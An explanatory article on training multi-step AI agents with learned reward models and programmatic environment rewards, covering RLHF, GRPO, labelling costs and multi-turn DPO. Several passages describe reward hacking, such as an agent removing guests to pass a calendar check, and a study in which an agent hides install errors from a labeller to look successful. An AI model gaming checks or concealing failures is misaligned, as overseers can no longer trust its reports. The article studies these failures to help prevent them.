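# Learned reward models and environment rewards in training multi-step AI agents

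## What are reward models, environment rewards and multi-step tasks?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things, scoring the results and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models first used it widely to make chatbots more helpful. The score came from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people tend to prefer. Developers now also train language models as agents that edit code, fill in web forms or call software tools over many steps, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. For these tasks the score often comes from an ordinary program that checks what happened, for instance by running a test suite.

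### A meeting to move

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's design review to a time on Friday afternoon when everyone can come. The agent can search the calendar, open events, look up when colleagues are free, change an event and send messages. In one possible attempt, the agent searches Thursday for "design review" and finds two events. It opens both and picks the one with the user's team on the guest list. It looks up the five guests' calendars for Friday, finds that all are free at 3 p.m., moves the event and tells the user.

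The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on and gets observations from. Here, that includes the calendar software, the database behind it, and the user and colleagues if they can reply. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with its actions and observations in order. The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. In this case, it could be 1 if the review ends up on Friday afternoon in a slot when all five guests are free, and 0 otherwise.

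Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment*, for example, gives an agent a set of calendar tools. The developer supplies a starting database, a user's request and SQL queries (database look-ups) that check afterwards whether the agent completed the request.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) expresses the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability that the policy picks the action it picked and the probability that the environment then responds as it did. Training changes only the policy's probabilities, not how the calendar or a colleague responds to a given action.

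### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set the pattern for chat models with InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI then reused for ChatGPT. Hired labellers first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on preference pairs taken from these rankings. Each pair is two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one, so a ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Finally, the policy (the model being trained) answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement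 learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the policy towards higher-scoring answers.

The reward model, r, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so a labeller should choose A roughly three times in four. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, and training changes the two scores much more in the second case.

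Lambert points out that the formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. A Bradley-Terry reward model can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but no point on its scale marks where an answer starts to count as correct. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores to make the labellers' own answers average 0. A reward of 1 for a successfully moved meeting, by contrast, indicates that the agent completed the task.

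In the third step the policy does not maximise the reward model's score alone. Training subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

penalty = β × log(probability of the answer under the policy / its probability under the starting model)

With β set to 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.3 points of reward. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. This penalty is usually called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is this log ratio averaged over the policy's answers. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Most of their comparisons were between answers from the models they had trained by imitation, so the reward model's scores were best supported for similar text. A high score may mean very little for very different text, which the penalty discourages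 the policy from producing.

The results made the method standard. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### One answer, or many steps

Much of this worked because the task had a simple structure. The policy receives one prompt and gives one answer, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, where a player pulls a lever once and sees the payout. The policy produces the answer one word at a time, but the whole answer counts as a single action because nothing from outside arrives between the words.

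The labeller's position is just as convenient, because the prompt and the competing answers on the screen are nearly all of the relevant evidence. However, a factual claim may need looking up, and the labeller is seldom the person who wrote the prompt. InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. For single answers, then, a reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did.

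*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models RLHF on single answers as a decision process with one step and no uncertainty about what follows the action. It models an agent's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. At each step, the environment has a true state, the agent receives an observation that shows only part of that state, and the next state depends on the current state, the agent's action and possibly chance.

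So part of the state is hidden. In the calendar example, one guest's calendar may be private, or the search tool may cut its results short. The office simulation *WorkBench* (2024) has a calendar search that returns at most five events, so an agent that stops after one search may never see the right meeting. A user's priorities can also be hidden. *PEARL* (2026), a project on scheduling assistants, generates calendar conflicts from rules, hidden from the agent, about which meetings matter most to a user. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* reports that success in the Calendar Gym, the simulation behind Hugging Face's environment, dropped from roughly 90% on explicit tasks to around 40% on ambiguous ones. Missing information probably explains at most part of this drop, since more than half of the failures came from malformed tool inputs.

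Chance also affects the outcome. A colleague may take the 3 p.m. slot while the agent is still checking calendars, or may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The same actions can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so the reward for a single attempt is a noisy measure of how good the policy is. How much this matters depends on the environment. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a training framework for agents, assumes that the state and the action determine what happens next. This assumption is reasonable for a frozen copy of a database, but much less so for a person or a model simulating one.

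The consequences of a step can also appear much later. If the agent picks the wrong "design review" at its second step, the attempt fails even if every later step is correct. A score at the end shows that the attempt failed, but not which steps were responsible. Finding those steps is the problem of *credit assignment*, which gets harder as the trajectory gets longer.

Finally, some actions cannot be undone. A terrible answer from a chat model in training has no consequences, but an agent that moves the wrong meeting and then moves it back has already sent notifications to the attendees. A check of the calendar alone would score that attempt the same as one without the mistake. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) counted unintended harmful actions, such as emails to the wrong person. GPT-4 took them in 26% of tasks in 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in 1.9% in 2026, but the paper still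 reports occasional mistakes with irreversible results.

### Environment reward, reward model and judge

An *environment reward* is a reward that a program, called the *verifier*, computes from what happened in the environment without using a learned model. (Some earlier research used "verifier" for trained models that check answers.) In *WorkBench*, the verifier compares the final state of five databases with the correct final state, so the agent can take any route, including one where it makes a mistake and then fixes it.

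A *reward model* is a model trained specifically to score answers or trajectories. The Bradley-Terry model above is the most common type. A *judge* is a general-purpose language model that is given grading instructions in its prompt and has no special training in grading. Lambert attributes the popularity of judges to the cost of human preference data. Rewards from either source are *learned rewards*, because the score depends on a neural network's evaluation of the trajectory.

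Learned reward models and environment rewards both give the training algorithm a number. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) still treats training against a learned judge and training against a program as separate crafts, and there is good reason to, because the two rewards fail in different ways. A verifier fails where its author overlooked something, and anyone can read the code and repair it. Styles and Miller found such a fault in a WorkBench task that asked the agent to push back the user's first meeting by two hours. The meeting would have ended at 18:30, and the instructions forbade meetings that end after 18:00. An agent that rightly refused failed the check until the authors shortened the delay. A learned reward can't be repaired by correcting a line of code. It can also respond to how a trajectory reads, so a confident closing message may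 raise the score of an attempt that achieved nothing.

Some arrangements are harder to place, and the useful thing to ask is what computes the score at the moment of scoring.

A test suite written by a language model provides an environment reward, because a program runs the tests and reports passes and failures. The tests may well contain the model's misunderstandings, just as a human author's tests would contain theirs. But those misunderstandings don't change once the tests are written, and nothing the agent writes about its own work can change the results.

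A reward model trained on test results gives a learned reward, even though a program produced its labels. Developers run tests on many attempts, record which passed, and train a model to predict the result from the trajectory. The model can then score attempts at tasks that have no tests. Its score is a prediction of the test result, regardless of how developers set up the training. Lambert notes that some teams use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, which gives a preference-style reward model with unusually clean labels.

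Simulated users are the case most likely to cause confusion. Many agent environments include a language model that plays the customer or colleague. If the reward is 1 whenever this model ends the conversation by saying it is happy with the new meeting time, the simulated user is acting as a judge, because a model's opinion decides the score. That would still be true if a small program were added to search the transcript for the words "thank you". If the reward instead comes from querying the calendar database after the conversation, it is an environment reward, even though the environment contains a model.

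Either kind of reward can produce a *false success*, where a failed trajectory is counted as a success. A single false success may be an accident. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose the verifier for the design review checks only that the event is on Friday afternoon and that nobody on the guest list has a clash. An agent that removes the two busiest guests will pass. If the policy does this once by chance, training makes it more likely, and the agent may soon remove guests routinely. This requires no intention to cheat, since the update favours whatever scored well. Comparing the whole final database with the right answer would catch this particular hack.

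Reward hacking can look like success on a training dashboard. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Detecting the problem required measuring accuracy separately from reward.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An *outcome reward* is one score for the whole trajectory, given at its end. *AgentGym-RL* uses a number between 0 and 1 that measures how completely the agent did the task. A *process reward* is a score for each step or turn. In the calendar task it might give 0.2 for opening the right event and 0.2 for checking every guest's calendar, before anyone knows how the attempt will end.

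This distinction is independent of the one between environment and learned rewards. A program can give the 0.2 for opening the right event, if the developer knows which event is right, and a judge can read a finished trajectory and give it a single score. Zhang and colleagues define the agent's reward in a way that can combine a reward for completing the task with smaller rewards for progress, with zero at all other steps. The smaller rewards make credit assignment easier, but someone must decide what counts as progress, and an agent may have good reason to work in an order the designer did not foresee.

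### Learning from a group of attempts

How informative a reward of 1 is depends on how often the policy earns it. Another success on a task that the policy nearly always completes provides little new information. Training algorithms therefore use an *advantage*, the amount by which an attempt did better or worse than expected. PPO trains an extra model to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now common in agent training, doesn't need this extra model. It has the policy attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the expected reward.

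Say the policy tries to move the design review eight times. Three attempts succeed and earn 1, and five fail and earn 0. The average is 3/8, or 0.375. Each success lies 0.625 above it and each failure 0.375 below. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which is 0.484:

- each of the three successes gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29
- each of the five failures gets −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77

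*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Here the positive advantages total 3.87 and the negative ones total −3.87. The update makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. In the basic version, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a failed attempt began with a good search, the update makes that search less likely too.

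With right-or-wrong rewards, the size of an advantage depends only on how many attempts succeeded. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a success's advantage as the square root of failures over successes, which for this group is √(5/3), again 1.29. A lone success among eight attempts gets √7, or 2.65, the largest value possible in a group of that size. This is useful when the agent has finally solved a hard task, but if the success is false, a flawed trajectory gets the strongest possible reinforcement. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which lowers the lone success's advantage to 0.875.

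If all eight attempts fail, each one scores exactly the average, so every advantage is 0. Every advantage is also 0 if all eight succeed. In both cases the policy learns nothing from the group, although the attempts took just as long to run. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question that the policy first solves on its tenth try. A group of eight would end two tries before that success, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

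If a policy succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is over 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.05 and only 8% at p = 0.01, so success and failure alone provide almost no signal on a long task that the agent can barely do. The problem does not go away as the policy improves. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studied agents that operate phone apps, found that groups of attempts with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common, as the policy became consistently right on some tasks and consistently wrong on others.

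These groups also shrink the update from the other groups. *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that the update is an average over every trajectory in the batch, so if half of them have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them. In its experiments with groups of eight, about 40% of trajectories had zero advantage. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, deals with this by running extra tasks and discarding every group that is all right or all wrong until the batch is full. With this change, training reached the same performance sooner.

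A learned reward seldom produces exact ties, but GRPO magnifies even small differences between scores. Suppose a reward model scores eight failed attempts, four at 0.31 and four at 0.33. The average is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as it would give four real failures and four real successes. If the gap of 0.02 reflects real progress towards moving the meeting, the policy learns something that a pass-or-fail check would have missed. But if the gap is noise in the reward model, the policy is trained on that noise just as strongly.

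## Why is it hard to collect human preferences over what agents do?

The experiments that began RLHF used agents, and collecting preferences for them was easy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained policies on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without giving them the score or the usual reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of the policy's behaviour. They picked the better clip, called a tie, or said they couldn't compare the two, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

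While the policy trained on the reward model's scores, contractors compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The reward model scored each moment of both clips, and the Bradley-Terry formula used the two totals to predict which clip a contractor would prefer. With 700 comparisons per task, the robotics policies came close to those trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

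This worked because a clip showed nearly everything people needed to judge the behaviour. A person can see whether a robot is upright without knowing what it did a minute earlier. The standard robotics rewards also penalise large torques, which people can't see in a video, so the team removed that penalty from the tasks.

An agent's log is mostly text: search results, file contents, error messages and the agent's own commentary. A two-second excerpt might be one line that opens a calendar event, and whether that was a good action depends on the user's request and on search results from several steps earlier. Screenshots don't necessarily make the work easier to judge. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a 115-step recording of someone making a logo, paired with an instruction that asks for a triangle, but the recording shows a pentagon. Because the recolouring and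 export go as requested, the work looks finished, and a labeller who skims the recording could easily approve it.

### The cost of reading

Christiano and colleagues found that judging time grew roughly in line with clip length, once people had worked out what was happening. Published timings for agent trajectories are far longer and vary by a factor of nearly 40. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) reports under five minutes per trajectory for annotators who stepped through the agent's observations and actions as text and wrote one comment on what it had done well or badly. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 800 human hours for 1,019 trajectories, or 47 minutes each, with three annotators per trajectory and further review. Lù and colleagues' vendor reported three review passes totalling 3.15 hours per recording, with a median length of 121 steps.

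Suppose a developer wants 50,000 preference pairs and uses each trajectory in only one pair. People must then read 100,000 trajectories. The table is based on these timings and an assumed wage of $30 an hour. It also includes the video clips and a chat judgement for comparison. The chat judgement took about 57 seconds in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of individual evaluators' preferences.

| What people compare | Time per pair | Hours for 50,000 pairs | Wages |
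|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips of 1–2 seconds | 3–5 seconds | 42–69 | $1,250–$2,100 |
| Chat answers | 57 seconds | 790 | $24,000 |
| Agent trajectories, one quick reading | 10 minutes | 8,300 | $250,000 |
| Agent trajectories, three annotators and review | 94 minutes | 78,500 | $2.4 million |
| Long desktop recordings, three review passes | 6.3 hours | 315,000 | $9.5 million |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the last three rows come to about 4, 39 and 158 person-years. These estimates are crude. Ranking four attempts at the same task yields six pairs from only four readings, so it would cut the totals by two thirds. But wages are only part of the price. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs from $1 to more than $10 in 2026, while the chat row implies less than 50 cents in wages.

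The five-minute figure is evidence that labelling can be quick. Zhu and colleagues also improved a web agent and a game-playing agent with only 18 commented trajectories per round. But their annotators were five of the paper's authors, and an annotator can comment on whatever they noticed, while a preference label can be wrong because of something they missed. Five minutes is probably enough to label a short web task with a visible result, but far too little for a hundred steps across two desktop applications.

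### What a label contains

Reading trajectories produces very little data, because a choice between two of them carries at most one bit of information, however long they are. A contractor who compares a pair of video clips every four seconds can supply up to 900 bits an hour, while one who spends 94 minutes on each pair of agent trajectories can supply at most about 0.6 bits an hour.

Some preference labels also record how much better one answer is. Lambert describes scales with five or eight points for this, although developers often reduce the ratings to a single winner before training. A success label records whether a trajectory completed its task, but not which of two successful trajectories is better. For *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for efficient tool use, annotators read two successful attempts at the same task and chose the more efficient one or called a tie. Zhu and colleagues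 collected comments that praise or criticise particular behaviours, and a language model typically extracted one or two such points per trajectory.

For credit assignment, the most useful label would name the step that went wrong, but people often disagree about which step that is. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science read failed trajectories and marked the step that caused the failure. Pairs of students who read the same trajectory chose the same step 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports much higher agreement on its labels (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.78 to 0.94). But the study describes labeling its 63,000 steps entirely by hand as prohibitively expensive, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people checked them.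 The shared draft probably explains some of the agreement.

### Pairs that drift apart

A chat labeller compares two answers to the same prompt, but two attempts by an agent may share only the initial request. In the calendar task, the agent might ask the user which design review they mean in one attempt, and open both events and guess correctly in the other. After that, the agent has different information in each attempt, so comparing step 5 of one with step 5 of the other makes little sense. The labeller has to compare whole attempts, and needs background to do so. *RideWay* gave annotators the task scenario and grading rubric because a tool call that looks redundant may have been a necessary check.

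Chat developers have a partial solution for long conversations, which is to have labellers choose between replies at every turn and continue the conversation from the one they chose. Each comparison then starts from a shared history. Lambert reports that labellers normally state a preference only on the last reply. Judging every reply requires the developer to keep the model running while the labeller types, and people who write their own prompts may favour answers that agree with them. To apply the same procedure to an agent, labellers would have to choose between two actions at every step, before anyone knows how either will turn out.

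Agent pairs also cost more to generate than chat pairs. A chat pair needs two generated answers, but an agent pair needs two complete attempts, each with a fresh copy of the environment and perhaps a hundred calls to the model. Running the environment cost less than labeling in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of an Atari run at about $25 and the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36 at the US minimum wage.

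### Labels that go stale

The policy changes during training, so old comparisons gradually stop reflecting its behavior. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, some policies then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from early play. A program supplied the labels, so the result wasn't due to human error.

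Commercially bought labels are hard to keep current while an agent is training. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches and puts the cost of a smaller one at around $500,000. Buyers must book labellers for coding and mathematics weeks ahead, expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. By then, the agent may no longer make the mistakes labelled in the first batch.

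### Outcomes or decisions?

It is also unclear what people judge by when they compare two pieces of behaviour. The 2017 method assumes that they add up the rewards they see in each clip, a sum called the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is *regret*, the amount by which the actions fell short of the best possible ones. If chance plays no part in the environment,

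regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that a perfect policy would collect from that state onwards. Perfect actions have a regret of zero.

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip has a regret of 0, but the second has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Knox and colleagues put the difference in regret into the same formula, which gives the first clip a 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) chance of being preferred, or about 98%.

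In an experiment where human labellers compared behaviour in a simple grid world, regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and the resulting rewards trained better policies. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when developers fit the partial-return model to preferences that reflect regret. But the regret model assumes labellers can recognise a good decision, which is much easier in a grid world than in an unfamiliar code repository.

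For agents, the difference matters most if a developer shows labellers excerpts to save reading time. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two full attempts on a frozen copy of a calendar database meet these conditions, but 20-step excerpts generally don't. Nor does an attempt affected by chance, such as one in which someone else took the 3 p.m. slot first. One labeller might mark that attempt down for its result, while another might excuse it because the agent chose sensibly, and the developer can't tell from the label alone which of these happened.

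### Rewarding the appearance of success

A labeller may see only part of what an agent did, such as a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF under this condition. In its model, the labeller forms a belief about which events could have produced the log, and rates the trajectory by its average value under that belief. Training then favours trajectories that look good in the log.

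In one paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then a package called CUDA, and it can discard error messages by adding a suffix to its command. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping CUDA is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a failure with a hidden error −7. A labeller who finds both explanations equally likely gives a log that doesn't mention CUDA a value of −3.5. An agent that fails therefore scores better by hiding the error, even though hiding it is worse. This incentive disappears only if the labeller thinks a hidden failure is at least 5/7 (71%) likely whenever the log doesn't mention CUDA.

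Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the policy scores better with the labeller, but the labeller also overestimates it by more. In *overjustification*, the policy sacrifices real value so that the labeller underestimates it less. For example, an agent may produce long logs that nobody wants because a suspicious labeller takes silence as a sign of failure. Suppose each state always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best to the labeller isn't truly optimal. They prove that this policy must show at least one of the two faults when compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse.

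Building the labeller's beliefs into the training led to the best action in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. However, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the labeller would mind the suppression. The experiments were also tiny and used an artificial labeller whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly. In practice it may be simpler to show labellers the hidden state, such as the list of installed packages, but a program that can fetch that list can often check it too, without a labeller.

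### Pairs made from successes and failures

Some researchers therefore use scores from the environment to decide which trajectory is preferred. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ETO, which starts by training a policy to imitate expert trajectories. The policy then attempts each training task once, and the environment scores the attempt. If the score differs from the expert's, the two trajectories form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the winner. If both succeed, ETO discards the pair. The policy then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes winners more likely relative to losers without a separate reward model. The cycle can then repeat.

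With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ETO raised the average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 on a simulated shopping site and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar variations of simulated science experiments. PPO, which trained directly on the environment's rewards, reached 64.2 on the shopping site and 51.7 on the science experiments. The tasks were short, with expert trajectories averaging about 5 turns for shopping and 14 for science.

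The label on each of ETO's pairs records only which of two environment rewards was higher, not a human preference. It omits the size of the difference, so 0.9 against 0.8 produces the same label as 1 against 0. It also carries over errors in the rewards. A false success can produce a wrong label, and if the verifier doesn't check whether an email went to the wrong person, the labels don't reflect that mistake either. ETO also gets no training signal from two successes, where human judgements such as the efficiency labels in *RideWay* can add the most information.

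ETO's successors mostly change where they make the comparison. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) compares branches that start from the same state, which avoids the problem of attempts drifting apart. Its only supervision is still the environment's final reward. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes states from an expert's trajectory and pairs the expert's action with the policy's own action in each state. This requires no new attempts in the environment, but it assumes that the expert's action is better, so training may penalise an alternative that works just as well.

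Another approach is to learn more from each human label. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) combines preferences with ranked examples of good and bad behaviour. This method beat the alternatives when feedback was scarce. However, a program generated the preferences from the true reward, so it's unclear how much labour the method would save with real people.

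### Reactions from real users

People who use a deployed model also react to its answers without being paid. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) looked for such reactions in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model sorted the follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers reclassified some neutral messages as positive because the same user was happy in a neighbouring turn, and dropped the other neutral ones, which left 186,000 labelled answers.

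The larger of the two reward models trained on this data scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that includes misleading differences in style, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. The larger model scored 86.0% on the more general RewardBench, behind most of the others. Models trained on the same amount of feedback did better when it came from more users.

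However, user reactions can be misleading. People complain when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that came from such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy on cases where refusal was right dropped from 90.4% to 28.5%.

All of these labels are for single chat answers. An agent's user, much like the labeller with only a log, often sees the closing message before the consequences. For example, the user may thank the agent for moving a design review, then find out on Friday that two guests can't come. The user's complaint would be a better label than the thanks, but it may arrive in a new conversation, with nothing to connect it to the steps that caused the problem.

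## How is a reward learned from comparisons of whole trajectories?

A preference pair records that one whole trajectory is better than another, but training has to change the probabilities of individual actions. Researchers usually connect the two by assuming, as Christiano and colleagues did for their video clips, that every step earns a reward and that the Bradley-Terry formula compares the totals.

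Suppose A and B are three-step attempts to move the design review, with total rewards of 2 and 1. The formula gives A a 0.73 chance of being preferred, just as it would for single answers that score 2 and 1. A reward model could reach A's total with step rewards of (2, 0, 0), which credit the search that found the right event, or (0, 0, 2), which credit the final move, or even (12, −20, 10). Only the total enters the formula, so all three give the same probability and the same loss.

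Comparing more pairs of trajectories doesn't necessarily determine how reward should be divided among steps. A reward model can give 2 points for a good search and then deduct 2 at whichever later step ruins the attempt. In an environment without chance, this gives every trajectory the same total as giving 2 points for success at the end. As with single answers, adding 5 points to every attempt at a task changes no prediction, but adding a constant to every step can, because attempts may differ in length. An extra 0.1 per step gives a 20-step attempt one point more than a 10-step one.

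The split of reward between steps doesn't affect which policy is best, because two reward models that agree on every trajectory's total rank all policies identically. The split does matter when training uses the step rewards separately. If rewards count for 10% less with each later step, step rewards of (2, 0, 0) are worth 2 and (0, 0, 2) only 1.62. It also matters if a developer treats the step rewards as a solution to the credit assignment problem, because they may just reflect how the reward model happened to fit the totals.

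### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which ETO used to train on its pairs without a reward model, relies on a mathematical fact about the penalised training goal from RLHF, which is the reward minus β times the log ratio between the policy and the starting model. For a single answer, the policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

best policy's probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

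Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(best policy's probability / starting probability) + β × log Z

Calculating Z would require scoring every possible answer. But two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing the best policy with the policy being trained, and adjusts that policy to maximize the probability of the labels. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the winner's initial probability and halved the loser's gives the label a probability of 0.53. Training then continues to raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

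An agent's trajectory has a different state at each step, and each state has its own normalizing constant Z, so the Z terms may not cancel when two trajectories are compared. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why ordinary DPO doesn't suit agents. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the terms do cancel if the environment is deterministic.

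Their derivation uses the value of a state, V, which is the best average result obtainable from there, counting the final reward and the penalties still to come. For the best policy, each step satisfies

β × log(best policy's probability / starting probability) = expected value after the action − value before it

After the last step, the value is the trajectory's reward. Suppose a trajectory starts in a state worth 0.5, moves through states worth 0.8 and 0.6, and ends with a reward of 1. Its three scaled log ratios are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. They add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the starting value. The values in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once.

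Two attempts at the same task also share their starting value, so that cancels too. If S is the sum of the scaled log ratios along a trajectory, the loss for a pair is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(S(loser) − S(winner))))

The objective is the same as ordinary DPO, with the log ratios summed over the agent's actions. In theory, each log ratio measures how much an action improved the agent's prospects. The training method iStar uses this kind of objective to score single steps.

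### When chance decides the winner

If the environment involves chance, the values no longer cancel exactly. The agent's action determines only the expected value of the next state, and the actual value may be higher or lower. Adding up the steps now gives

reward = S + starting value + luck

where luck is the sum of all the differences between actual and expected values.

Suppose the agent asks a colleague to give up the 3 p.m. slot, and she agrees half the time. If the attempt is worth 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, luck contributes +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Two attempts that ask the same question can therefore differ by a full point purely because of her answer, but DPO attributes the whole difference to the agent's actions. The question appears in both trajectories and cancels, so the update makes the agent's actions after the yes more likely and its actions after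 the no less likely. If the agent responded to the no by honestly reporting that no slot was free, it learns to do that less often.

Luck accumulates over a trajectory. If each of 25 steps randomly shifts the value with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total shift has a standard deviation of 0.25. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate the values and correcting each pair for luck, but this loses much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

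Multi-step DPO is therefore safest in frozen databases and code sandboxes, apart from things like timeouts and tests that pass only sometimes.

### Leaving out the environment's text

An agent's transcript contains both the agent's actions and text from the environment, such as search results and error messages. The true probability of an error message depends on the software, not the policy, so it cancels in the log ratio.

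If a developer treats the transcript as one long answer, the probability of the error message doesn't cancel, because the loss then includes the language model's own predictions of that message, which change in training. The update trains the model to raise the probability of tool outputs in winning trajectories and lower that of tool outputs in losing ones, though the model controls none of these outputs. Developers avoid this by masking, which means leaving the environment's tokens out of the loss while still letting the model read them.

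Xiong and colleagues tested this on models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter in up to six rounds. The models first learned from example solutions. In each of three training iterations, they then made 30 attempts per problem, and a program checked the final answers. The researchers discarded right answers that followed an ignored error message, then randomly drew one right and one wrong attempt to form a pair. Each iteration produced 15,000 to 20,000 pairs, all labelled by an environment reward. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, followed by accuracy on the harder MATH.

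| Model | After imitation | DPO without masking | DPO with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma 1.1, 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral v0.3, 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
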